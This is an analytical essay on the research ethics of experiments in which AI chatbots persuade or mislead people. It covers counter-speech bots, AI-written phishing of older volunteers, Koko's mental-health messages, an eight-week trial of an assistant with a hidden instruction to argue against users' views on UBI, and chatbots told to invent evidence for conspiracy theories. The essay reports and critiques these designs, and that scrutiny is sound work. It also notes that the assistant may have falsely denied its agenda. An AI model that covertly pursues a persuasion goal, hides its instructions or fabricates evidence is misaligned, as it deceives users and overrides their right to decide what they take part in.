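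Krafft and colleagues designed their guidelines to keep such studies within minimal risk. The guidelines advise researchers to use bots only where bots are already common, and to have them do nothing unusual. To avoid harm, researchers should use keyword filters or a prepared library of content, and keep the bots from misstating facts or becoming "unduly personal". In sensitive areas, a human should stay partly in control. The guidelines allow researchers to break a site's terms of service only if they can't answer the question otherwise, the benefits outweigh the harm, and the committee approves the breach.

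Two of these safeguards now work less well. A prepared library doesn't help when a model writes a new reply each time. As undisclosed bots spread, more sites meet the condition of already having them, even though the people on those sites never agreed to the bots. Krafft and colleagues mentioned a stricter rule that would allow bots only where people know that bots are present. They also admitted that their guidelines would probably satisfy a review board without meeting the Belmont Report's strictest demands.

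### Replies to hateful posts on X

Counter-speech is a direct reply that urges someone to reconsider a hateful post. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested whether a language model could write it well. In June and July 2024 they searched X for hateful keywords, checked the posts by hand, and randomly assigned 2,778 of the people who wrote them to five groups. People in four of the groups each got one public reply that either appealed to their empathy or warned them of the consequences of such posts. The reply was either a stock message or one that Meta's Llama 3 had written for that post. The fifth group got no reply.

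The replies came from accounts that the team had designed to look like ordinary users. The accounts had unisex English names, were at least three months old, and had posted comments about sunsets and shared NASA's posts. Unlike the Zurich bots, they claimed no ethnicity, nationality or beliefs, and a person operated each one. The recipients did not know they were in an experiment.

A review board at LMU Munich approved the study, and the researchers checked every post manually, partly to meet its requirements. Bär and colleagues argue that users consented to public replies when they accepted X's terms of service. But accepting that strangers may reply is different from agreeing that a university may assign the replies at random and then score two weeks of one's posts for toxicity. If accepting the terms were enough, participants in every covert experiment that consisted of public posts would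 have consented.

The team would have done better to argue for a waiver. One polite reply adds little to the ordinary risks of posting on X, and people who knew that researchers were studying hate speech would probably have been more careful about what they wrote. Bär and colleagues do not say whether the board relied on the terms of service or on an argument like this one.

| Reply received | Deleted the hateful post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
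|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Stock message, empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Stock message, warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| AI-written, empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| AI-written, warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

The stock warning worked best. People who received it later wrote about one fewer hateful post than people who got no reply. The AI-written replies did no better than the stock ones overall and did worse on some measures, but the evidence that they backfired is weak. Four of the 18 main comparisons were statistically significant, all with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

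Tailored replies did better in more recent work. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) found that replies can be more persuasive when models draw on people's past Reddit comments. The researchers recommend that anyone using such a system on a live platform disclose the use of AI, limit profiling and let both users and communities opt out.

If the empathetic replies made people less likely to delete hateful posts, the harm fell mainly on the groups those posts attacked. Members of those groups, like the bystanders on ChangeMyView, were not research subjects, so a US committee could have overlooked them.

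A Polish team had already tried something similar with an account that was openly a bot. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, posted 753 replies by GPT-4 under tweets hostile to Ukrainian refugees, although their prompt told the model that it was "a Polish person" with humanitarian values. The team informed the ethics committee of a European university it does not name and ran the experiment under the committee's supervision. It doesn't say whether the committee formally approved the study or on what ground, and it reports no debriefing.

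Podolak and colleagues found that among hostile tweets that started a thread and gained at least ten further views, those the bot answered drew 23% fewer likes per view than those it left alone. For tweets that gained at least a hundred views, the drop was smaller and could have been chance. Other users replied to the answered tweets about two and a half times as often per view, so the bot may have started arguments as well as discouraging likes.

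The experiment weakens the case for hiding that an account is artificial, because an openly artificial account still seems to have changed how people treated a post. It doesn't settle the matter, since nobody measured whether the people who wrote the tweets changed their minds.

The Polish team also took human screening seriously. Its reviewers rejected 406 of 1,282 draft replies, 238 of them because the original tweet was not hateful. The Zurich team also had a human read every comment, but that reader let through hundreds of invented identities.

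### Test phishing on older volunteers

Phishing emails lure people into clicking a link, often as the first step in stealing money or passwords. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, recruited from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club. The volunteers gave informed consent to "a behavioral study on emails" and then received one to three fake messages, such as an offer of free coffee at a charity event. Twelve (11%) clicked a link, which took them straight to a page explaining that they had been part of a study, where the researchers asked follow-up questions.

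Journalists helped recruit the volunteers and interview some of them afterwards. According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, the volunteers were unpaid and nobody took any money or banking information from them. The reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool people. Five of the nine drew clicks.

The 11% figure is a poor guide to how often real scams succeed. Picking the best emails raised it, while telling people they were in a study of emails probably lowered it. Someone who clicks is also still several steps away from losing money.

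Heiding and Lermen report that an institutional review board approved the study, but not which board or by which route. They also don't describe warning the volunteers that the study would mislead them. If they gave no warning, the study could not have qualified for the US exemption for benign behavioural interventions. Even with a warning, it might have failed the exemption's condition about embarrassment, because many people would be embarrassed to learn that they fell for a scam. A committee could still have approved the study with an alteration of consent if it judged the risk minimal.

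Only the people who clicked saw the debriefing page. Heiding and Lermen describe nothing similar for the other 96, some of whom may still not know which of their emails were fake. The researchers had everybody's address and could easily have emailed those 96 people an explanation.

Even so, the study is good evidence against the claim that a realistic test has to be secret. The emails went to people's own inboxes, and the volunteers had agreed to take part without knowing what to look for. Heiding and Lermen think taking part made people more cautious than usual. This is a real limitation, but they could state which way it biased the result.

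### Koko's messages to distressed users

Koko is a mental-health service where people anonymously send each other short messages of support. In October 2022, it let helpers use GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft replies that they could edit, send or reject. The test involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages.

Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced the results on Twitter the following January. In the thread, which Edwards quotes in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, Morris said that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those that people had written alone, and that response times halved to under a minute. Koko had nevertheless dropped the feature, because "simulated empathy feels weird, empty". The tweets didn't include enough detail for anyone to check the results.

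Accounts differ on what the recipients knew. Morris had written that the messages stopped working once "people" learned that a machine had helped write them, and many readers took this to mean that Koko had not told its users. In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, he said that the "people" were himself and his team. He also said that Koko had explained the feature when users signed up, and that the AI-assisted messages carried a note that they were "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". But Koko promised "real people who truly get you" in its welcome text on the chat platform Discord. If the note appeared every time, recipients knew about the AI, but they may not have known that Koko was comparing their ratings of the messages.

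No ethics committee reviewed the test. Morris said that it "would be exempt" because he did not plan to publish the results. This misreads the Common Rule, whose exemptions depend on what researchers do to people and what data they keep, not on whether they publish. The exemption for benign interventions also covers only adults, and Koko serves teenagers too. The better explanation is that the rule did not bind Koko because the test was not federal research. Journalists also found the law confusing, and both Edwards and Gizmodo had to correct their first accounts of when research without consent is illegal.

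John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Gizmodo that people seeking mental-health support are vulnerable and that anyone trying unproven technology on them should "overly disclose" it. Morris conceded that it was an important question whether such work should go through ethics review. Neither account mentions a debriefing for the people who received the messages.

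### When a study does not count as research on people

Another of Koko's experiments did reach a university committee, which decided that the experiment did not need its review. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a short online exercise on young adults whose social media posts suggested that they might harm themselves. Software directed them to Koko's chatbot, which followed a script and did not use a language model. Those who seemed to be at risk were randomly given either a crisis hotline number or the exercise, which helped them write a safety plan. Ten minutes later, people given the exercise reported a larger drop in hopelessness than people given the hotline number. The 374 participants had accepted a privacy policy and terms of service that mentioned research, but there was no separate consent form.

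Stony Brook University's ethics office determined that the project was not human-subjects research, because Koko's staff had designed the experiment and collected the data, and the university's researchers only analysed records with identifying details removed. The decision follows the wording of the Common Rule, since the researchers neither interacted with the participants nor held identifiable information about them. As a result, the university did not review a randomised experiment on people who might be suicidal, even though its own researchers helped to publish it. Morris defended the lack of separate consent by arguing that another form at that moment would have driven many people away from help. He may well be right, and weighing such arguments is the job of a committee considering a waiver of consent.

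An earlier dispute raised the same question about a software study. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches (proposed code changes) to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They wanted to expose weaknesses in how open-source projects review code. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, write that the researchers neither informed the maintainers nor obtained proper approval first. The case led to calls for new ethics boards in computer science.

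Researchers can present a study like this as a test of a system. Whether it involves human subjects under the Common Rule then depends largely on whether they obtain information *about* a person. A researcher who phones a shop to ask when it opens talks to a person but learns nothing about that person. The Linux patches are a harder case. The study can be read as testing how well a review process worked, or as testing whether particular people could be fooled by trying to fool them. The second reading seems better, because the process consisted largely of people's judgements and the maintainers lost time and trust.

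Measuring how persuasive a chatbot is requires finding out what people believed before and after talking to it, which is information about those people. This makes it harder for researchers who test persuasive chatbots to make the same argument, that they are measuring a model and people's answers are only data about it. The argument is more plausible for a test of whether a platform's software detects bots, even though users would see the bots' posts there too.

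A committee that accepts a study as a test of a system never asks about risk, consent or debriefing. It usually bases that decision on the researchers' own description of their work.

### Bystanders and debriefing

Sen and colleagues compare experiments like these with medical challenge studies, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers and must take steps to stop the infection from spreading to anyone else. Researchers who post on a public platform can't contain their intervention this way. One of the tweets that the Polish bot answered gained more than 240,000 views while the team was monitoring it, although half of the thread-starting tweets in that group gained 78 or fewer. Not all of those viewers will have seen the bot's reply, but the team couldn't have debriefed the ones who did, because it had a count of views and no list of viewers.

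Researchers sometimes want to influence the bystanders. Podolak and colleagues counted likes from onlookers, and *Echoes of Norms* (2026) studies how counter-speech bots affect bystanders in online communities. If researchers record only totals, a committee might decide that the onlookers are not human subjects, even though the experiment aims to change their behaviour.

Debriefing is difficult even when a team knows whom it contacted. Bär and colleagues sent their debriefing message to everyone at once, at the end of the experiment. Since they followed each person for two weeks, anyone who received a reply on the first day must have waited about nine weeks for the debriefing. Fifteen people, about half a percent, then asked to leave the study. The low number could mean that few people minded or that few read the message. Another 99 people had changed their privacy settings or been suspended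 by X in the meantime, which may have made them harder to reach.

Debriefing people can also harm them. In a counter-speech experiment, the debriefing tells someone that a university has classed their post as hate speech, and the university may be wrong. Nearly a fifth of the Polish bot's draft replies were to tweets that the reviewers judged not to be hateful. A public debriefing would expose the accusation to others and draw fresh attention to the post, while a private message from an unknown account looks like spam or phishing. Koko would have had to tell people in distress that a machine had helped write the messages that comforted them. Researchers may still owe people the truth in all these cases, but the committee should read the proposed message before it approves the study.

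Krafft and colleagues suggested announcing the deception on the bot's own profile once the experiment ends. This takes almost no effort, singles nobody out, and lets bystanders read the notice as well as the people the bot addressed. But only people who visit the profile afterwards will see it, and if the platform bans the account, as Reddit did with the Zurich bots, the notice may disappear too.

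Researchers can debrief a whole community more easily on a forum with moderators, who can post one announcement where members already read, as ChangeMyView's moderators did. X as a whole has no equivalent. On such a forum, researchers could also have asked the moderators for permission before the experiment.

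## The eight-week hidden-persuasion trial judged exempt by Yale and Columbia

In August and September 2026, more than 1,300 Americans had access to an AI assistant secretly instructed to argue against their view of an economic policy. Unlike ChangeMyView's members, they had volunteered for a paid study and had read a warning that they might encounter persuasive information. Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt. That is surprising because the trial lasted eight weeks, and the federal advisory committee reads the most relevant exemption as limiting an intervention to a few hours on one day.

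### How the trial worked

People rarely bring up politics with an AI assistant, so a company that wanted to sway its users secretly would have to wait for a suitable conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much this approach would change users' views.

The team took email addresses from the voter files of California, Florida and South Dakota and invited 4.97 million registered voters. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, 4,423 in all. They used an assistant that the team had built, which could search the web and hold spoken conversations. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. After about four weeks, the team randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

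- The assistant of 1,422 people received a secret instruction about universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone with no conditions attached.
- Another 632 people used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey.
- The remaining 1,106 used the ordinary assistant throughout and had a neutral conversation in the final survey.

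People in every group earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

The secret instruction, headed "Private confidential goals", had the model argue against UBI with people who supported it and for UBI with people who opposed it. The team chose the model's side at random for 99 neutral people. When a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, the model had to include one or two sentences supporting its side. It could do this only once per conversation, and had to avoid mentioning UBI if no natural opening arose.

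The team had also run a shorter pilot, in which a hidden instruction praised social media.

| What people encountered | When the team measured opinions | Average shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden arguments about UBI for eight weeks | At the end of the eight weeks | 0.034 SD |
| One open conversation about UBI | Straight afterwards | 0.36 SD |
| Hidden praise of social media for nine days | During the pilot | 0.17 SD |
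| The same | Three weeks later | 0.10 SD |
| The same | About nine weeks after the pilot ended | 0.03 SD |

On a yes-or-no question about universal basic income, the hidden arguments moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The effect of the hidden arguments is only just distinguishable from zero.

One reason is that people rarely encountered the arguments. The assistant raised UBI in about 3.4% of the hidden-persuasion group's conversations, and about 60% of the group encountered the subject at least once. Software that classified the replies found that the assistant clearly argued its assigned side with only 44% of the group. The arguments were also weak when they appeared. The sentences naming UBI typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open-persuasion conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested they would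 give the assistant many openings had more than twice as many conversations in which it tried to persuade them as people expected to give few, but they were no more persuaded.

Some participants noticed the hidden persuasion. On a five-point scale, people in the hidden-persuasion group agreed slightly more than the control group that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences are barely statistically significant and about a tenth as large as those an open persuader produced. The averages don't show whether a few participants became certain that the assistant had an agenda or many became faintly suspicious.

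### The social-media pilot

The team ran the pilot on all 4,423 enrolled participants from 21 to 29 July, during the first weeks of ordinary use. They mainly wanted to test whether the software could give different instructions to different participants' assistants. When social media came up, some assistants argued that it benefits mental health, while the others gave a balanced account. The team instructed the persuasive assistants not to volunteer any harms, to steer web searches towards favourable evidence and never to disclose their aim.

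The pilot's first measured shift, 0.17 SD, was five times the main trial's result. This may be because the pilot's instruction was much less restrained and the team measured opinions while it was still active. The team also compared the pilot's assistant with a balanced one, not an uninstructed one, and had not registered the analysis in advance. Most of the shift came from two statements, that heavy social media use harms young people's mental health and that scientists agree social media is harmful. Agreement with the second was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks after the first measurement, although the difference was no longer significant by the final survey.

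The instruction required the model to stop advocating if a user expressed personal distress or showed any sign of a crisis, and instead to respond with empathy and point the person to appropriate help. The model was never to play down a user's own bad experience of social media or discourage professional care. The platform also alerted the researchers to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so they could step in.

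This was a sensible precaution, but it worked only if the model recognised distress. Suppose a mother asked whether her son's low mood might be related to the hours he spent on his phone. She is not in crisis, and the bad experience is her son's, so a model following the instruction could have acknowledged her worry in a sentence and gone back to the benefits of social media. Such mistaken reassurance could matter far more to a family than a changed opinion about cash payments.

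The assistant's general instructions included safety language, but the UBI instruction made no exception for users in distress. It treated conversations about jobs and money as openings to bring up UBI. Someone who had just lost a job might raise those subjects, and might want advice on paying the rent without a policy argument.

### Looking for the exemption

Velez and colleagues give a protocol number for each university but do not name an exempt category. Columbia University's *Institutional Review Regarding Human Subjects Research* explains that "exempt" means exemption from the regulations' requirements, "not exemption from IRB review". That both universities judged the trial exempt is some evidence that the decision was reasonable, though one office may have influenced the other.

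The exemption most likely to apply is the one for benign behavioural interventions. The trial easily meets some of its conditions, since the participants were adults and the data consisted mainly of survey answers and conversations. The main obstacle is that the intervention must be brief. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) does not define "brief", but its examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles in a noisy room and deciding how to divide a small sum of cash. University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3)* interprets the word as a few minutes or hours, while noting that there is no specific limit. The federal advisory committee's one-day limit ruled out two weeks of pleasant music in a nursing home, so it would also rule out eight weeks of political argument.

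The best defence of the exemption is that the persuasion itself was brief. The average participant in the hidden group had 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its side, and could have read all of those arguments in a minute or two. But the advisory committee counted the time from start to finish, and its position would also rule out avoiding the limit by treating most of the eight weeks as data collection. According to HHS, if an intervention and its data collection are difficult to separate, the whole activity should be brief. In this trial, each conversation both delivered the treatment and supplied data.

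The team had planned for more exposure, tuning the instruction so that the assistant would bring up UBI in 25% to 55% of test conversations. In live use it did so far less often, so in September the team added a lead story to the assistant's daily digest and then a set of suggested conversation starters. Every group received both, but the team had chosen them because they created openings for the hidden arguments.

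The exemption for surveys and interviews has no time limit, and Yale cited it by number in an exemption letter for a different study. It would cover the trial's weekly questionnaires, but it is limited to research that "only includes" such interactions, and an assistant that tries to change people's opinions goes beyond them. The advisory committee said the benign-intervention exemption might cover studies that the survey category excludes because they contain an intervention. The survey category also covers observation of public behaviour, but Harvard University's *Revised Rule Exempt Categories* excludes cases where the researcher intervenes, for example by offering people a supposedly lost wallet.

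Universities can add their own exempt categories for research that the Common Rule does not govern, and some have. The University of Nevada, Reno's *566. Exempt Review and Approval* lets reviewers apply a local "Flexibility Policy", and William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* lists a "FLEX Exempt" category alongside the federal ones. An eight-week trial could fit such a category. Columbia seems less likely to have one, because Columbia University's *The Revised Common Rule* puts all research first approved since January 2019 under the revised federal requirements.

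Both offices most likely used the benign-intervention exemption and read "brief" more generously than the advisory committee did. They were free to do so, because the committee's reading is not binding. But if an eight-week trial counts as brief because each hidden argument is short, a year-long trial would too, and the word would barely limit how long a study could run.

The other option was expedited review, which the advisory committee mentions for studies that don't qualify for the exemption. A single experienced reviewer could probably have approved the trial, with an alteration of consent to keep the instruction secret. The team would then have needed approval for the features it added in September, whereas under Yale's letter an exempt study goes back for review only if a change would affect its exempt status.

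### What a general warning covers

Another obstacle is that the exemption requires participants to agree in advance to any deception. Velez and colleagues report that the consent process disclosed the study's length, the payments, the instructions for getting started and "the possibility of exposure to persuasive information". They do not reproduce the form, which may have contained more. If their summary is complete, participants were told that they might encounter persuasion, but not that the researchers would conceal anything from them.

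Brown University advises researchers to tell participants that some parts of a study will not be explained until it ends. Adding such a sentence would have barely interfered with the trial, since it reveals neither the topic nor the method. It would also have committed the team to explaining those parts at the end.

The team's warning does have one advantage over Brown's. Its mention of persuasive information gives participants a useful hint about what to watch for, whereas from Brown's they learn only that some things will be explained later. The team thinks the hint may have made the hidden arguments less effective. In that respect, the participants were better protected than people in a standard deception study.

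Even so, few people would take the warning about "persuasive information" to mean that the assistant they asked about their taxes had been set up to persuade them, or that the researchers had looked up their opinion in order to argue against it. The phrase sounds like an article or an advertisement that they might come across during the study. Participants also read the warning when they enrolled in June or July, at least ten weeks before the hidden arguments ended in late September.

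Participants might not have learned about the persuasion by asking the assistant, because in tests DeepSeek kept its instructions confidential when questioned. A participant who asked whether it was trying to change their mind could have received a false answer. The Belmont Report requires researchers, not chatbots, to answer direct questions truthfully, but these researchers wrote the chatbot's instructions and labelled them confidential.

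Under UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance* (2023), the withheld information must also be unlikely to affect people's willingness to take part. The trial offers a little evidence on this, since people in the hidden-persuasion group became slightly less inclined to keep using the assistant, apparently because some sensed what it was doing. But disliking a product is different from refusing to join a paid study. The team could have got better evidence before the trial by describing the full design to a few hundred other voters and asking whether they would enroll. If nearly all had said yes, the general warning would have been much easier to defend.

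Such a general warning also doesn't limit the topics a study can raise. The same sentence covered arguments about cash payments and one-sided claims about mental health, and nobody reading it could have predicted either. It would also have covered arguments about vaccines or a candidate for governor. This kind of consent mostly tells people that they are in a study and can leave, so the committee has to decide which topics are acceptable.

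### Judging the risk before the result

The team began inviting people in late June, so the reviewers had presumably judged the trial exempt by then, and much of the evidence they had pointed towards strong effects. Their decision looks safe now that the result is known. If the estimate is right, about 14 of the 1,422 people in the hidden-persuasion group would answer a yes-or-no question about UBI differently.

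In March, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reported that leading models changed opinions more than standard campaign advertisements did. Kalla also co-authored the eight-week trial. The title of an April paper, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), bears directly on the exemption's condition about lasting effects. In mid-June, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI beat professional canvassers and world championship debaters, and was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

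Before launching the assistant, the team tested both models in single conversations about UBI with 1,000 people from Prolific, an online panel. DeepSeek shifted opinions by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD. A reviewer who knew those figures could not have assumed that eight weeks of hidden persuasion would have almost no effect.

There were also reasons to expect less persuasion. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had pointed out that a message must reach people before it can persuade them, and that survey experiments guarantee it does. Two later articles, which were not available to the reviewers, took a similar line. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (September 2026) argued that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real-world influence. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*,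 Tadepalli (November 2026) found no evidence that this had happened.

The researchers ran the trial because many people fear that chatbots could undermine democracy by persuading their users. If that fear was credible enough to justify an eight-week experiment, it is odd to judge the experiment low-risk by assuming the fear was mistaken.

The better argument for low risk, which holds whatever the effect size, is that participants would have suffered little harm even if the hidden persuasion had worked. They would have ended up with a different opinion about a policy that, as the team notes, has had versions endorsed by politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders, and they could have changed their minds again after hearing another good argument. People who join open persuasion experiments routinely accept that outcome. In this trial, the open conversation probably changed more than a hundred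 people's answers, far more than the hidden arguments did, so if a changed opinion were the harm, the open conversation would have been the riskier part of the study.

This defends the judgement about UBI fairly well, but two problems remain. First, people can object to an assistant with a secret agenda even if it never persuades them, because they have a right to decide what they take part in. Second, the pilot is harder to defend on the same question. If hidden praise of social media worked, some people might overlook a real problem in themselves or their children. Reviewers would have needed to know how strong and lasting the effect might be, which nobody knew.

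A committee can leave some decisions until a study is under way. This team asked participants about UBI every week, so reviewers could have set a limit on the shift in opinion and required the researchers to pause if the weekly answers passed it. They could also have asked for the pilot's first results before letting the main trial begin. The survey that found the 0.17 SD shift went out in late July, about a week before the hidden UBI arguments started.

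### The conversation logs

Participants held 202,521 conversations during the eight weeks. People ask assistants about symptoms, debts, bosses and marriages, so logs on this scale contain far more sensitive material than a questionnaire about economic policy. Each participant signed up with a code tied to an email address from the voter files, which the team also used to compare participants' party registration and voting history with other voters'. The team therefore had, or could easily have assembled, records linking people's private conversations to their names and politics.

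Participants could also upload a "handoff document" from another AI company's assistant, containing their preferences, instructions and past conversations. The software added this document to the model's standing instructions, alongside the secret goal. An assistant assigned to change someone's mind could therefore draw on a personal history that the person had supplied to get better help. Velez and colleagues do not report how many people uploaded a document or whether the model used the histories to shape its arguments. The Zurich team's bots on Reddit gained almost nothing from guessed profiles, but a real history could reveal much more.

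The researchers could read the transcripts on a dashboard. They needed some access to respond to safety alerts, which protected participants. They also used participants' messages to develop the persuasion. Before the trial began, they tested drafts of the secret instruction on the opening messages of real conversations and had software revise the wording until the arguments came up often enough and sounded natural. They then used the instruction on many of the same people. Whether participants had agreed to this depends on the consent form.

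The logs must also contain information about people who never joined the trial. If a participant named a sister and described her illness, the researchers obtained identifiable private information about the sister, who could arguably count as a human subject under the Common Rule. Surveys that ask about relatives raise a milder version of this problem, because researchers can leave those questions out. When an assistant answers anything, the logs record whatever its users choose to mention.

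The trial probably fails two of the three ways to meet the exemption's privacy condition, because its records could readily identify people and a leak could damage someone's reputation or job. The third way is a limited review of the privacy safeguards. Columbia describes this procedure as intended for sensitive, identifiable data, and its *Human Research Policy Guide* has separate standards for reviewing plans to store such data. Reviewers may therefore have scrutinized the logs more closely than the persuasion. Velez and colleagues do not say whether a limited review took place.

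### No reported debriefing

Velez and colleagues do not describe a debriefing. The exemption did not require one, but there is a strong case for telling participants about the persuasion afterward. They had relied on an assistant for everyday questions for two months without knowing that it favored one side, and they may have felt that the resulting opinions were entirely their own.

Debriefing would also have been unusually easy. The researchers had an email address for every participant and a record of every conversation, and had already used software to identify the conversations in which the assistant argued its side. They could have sent participants the exact passages, and told about 40% of the hidden-persuasion group that the subject had never come up. The Munich team that replied to hateful posts on X, by contrast, had to contact strangers through a platform it did not control.

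The team owed people who received the one-sided version of the pilot more than an explanation, because the model had withheld evidence about health from them. The team could have sent them the balanced account that the comparison group got. Such a correction might well work, since Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that corrections could reverse beliefs a chatbot had planted.

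The team had planned a second follow-up survey in late October, four weeks after the first, to see whether the effects lasted. It cancelled the survey because the first had found such a small effect. That makes sense for the hidden arguments, but the survey would also have shown whether the much larger shift from the open conversation had lasted. Without it, the trial can't show how many of the people who changed their minds in that conversation still held their new opinion when they voted in November's midterm elections.

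## Experiments that plant false beliefs and then correct them

Some researchers deliberately give people false beliefs to test how well an AI system can mislead them. The hidden arguments about cash payments in the eight-week trial could at worst change someone's opinion on a policy, but a chatbot that argues that the Moon landings were faked can leave someone believing something untrue. The researchers therefore need a debriefing that removes the belief. Costello and colleagues included an unusually elaborate debriefing in four experiments in which chatbots discussed conspiracy theories with 3,996 American adults. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) judged all four exempt.

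### From unsure to convinced and back

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for half believing it. The researchers kept only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. Common topics included the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the 9/11 attacks and the Moon landings. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversation typically lasted about five minutes, or nearly ten in the fourth experiment.

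Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points among people who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.1 points among people who heard the case against it. Study 2 used the ordinary GPT-4o, which misled people about as readily and raised belief by 11.9 points. In Study 3, the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, and the rise shrank to 4.6 points. Study 4 tested four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly didn't follow its instructions, argued against the theories and lowered belief by 14.0 points.

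After participants had rated their theory again, the researchers corrected the misleading conversations in two stages. Participants first read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood they had probably seen false claims. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions and was assigned to identify and rebut each false claim. Participants then rated the theory a third time.

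In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points between the second and third ratings, which left people 5.8 points below where they had started. (The initial rise doesn't quite match these figures because the researchers adjusted it for people's starting beliefs.) In Study 2, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below the start. The correction also reversed the effect in Study 4, where GPT-4o had to rebut the arguments of newer and more persuasive models.

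One participant in Study 2 began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction. Few people moved that far; in Study 1, only 7% of those who heard the case for their theory moved 40 points or more towards it.

Because the second chatbot had the transcript, it could correct false claims that the researchers didn't know about. Nobody could have written a standard correction, because participants chose their own theories and the first chatbot made up evidence during the conversations. The drawback is that a committee can't read the corrections in advance and can review only the written notice and the second chatbot's instructions.

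### What the exemption depended on

The experiments fit the exemption for benign behavioural interventions much better than the eight-week trial did. They were brief and the participants were adults, but the exemption's conditions on deception and lasting harm are harder to meet.

Participants must agree in advance to any deception, and these participants read in the consent statement that information in the study might not be accurate. This warning resembles the standard disclaimer that AI companies print beneath their chat windows. Regular chatbot users could have thought it referred to honest mistakes, but the researchers had allowed the chatbot to fabricate evidence. MIT evidently considered the warning sufficient. A committee that wanted real agreement to deception could have asked the researchers to add one sentence, telling participants that the AI might deliberately mislead them and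 that the researchers would correct any false information before the end.

The risk of lasting harm depended almost entirely on the correction, which nobody had tested when Study 1 began. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs for at least two months, which gave some reason for optimism. But that experiment weakened beliefs people already held, and its chatbot had not misled them first. Participants chose the theories, so the reviewers also couldn't know whether the conversations would be about the Moon landings or about medicine.

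A single exemption covered all four experiments, even though Claude Opus 4.6 in Study 4 was about twice as persuasive as GPT-4o in Study 2. Google also replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro during data collection for Study 4, so some participants talked to a model that no reviewer could have considered.

### Why corrections sometimes fail

People can go on believing something after a researcher admits to having made it up. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, gave them false scores, and then explained that the scores were invented. People given high scores still rated their own ability higher than people given low scores rated theirs. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers also explained how such beliefs survive a debriefing.

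Later experiments identified a related problem, the continued influence effect, in which people keep using misinformation in their reasoning even though they remember the correction. In a well-known experiment that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that paint and gas cylinders had been stored carelessly in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many participants still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained details of the fire. The correction worked better when it came with evidence of another cause, such as arson, perhaps because people are reluctant to give up an explanation without a replacement.

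The influence that remains after a correction is usually modest. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies and found that corrections removed most, but not all, of the influence of misinformation. Corrections worked better when they were coherent and came from the source of the misinformation. They worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had heard it repeatedly, or when time passed before the correction.

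By these standards, Costello and colleagues designed their correction well. It came within minutes, addressed the specific claims each person had heard, and could supply a replacement explanation. For instance, the participant who worried about chemical spraying learned that the trails behind aircraft are condensation.

However, their measure would probably miss the continued influence effect. They asked people directly how true the theory was, while Johnson and Seifert asked questions that people could answer with or without the discredited information. Someone might rate the spraying theory at 10 out of 100 and still think of it when asked why a government would pay for weather research. A few indirect questions after the correction would have tested for this.

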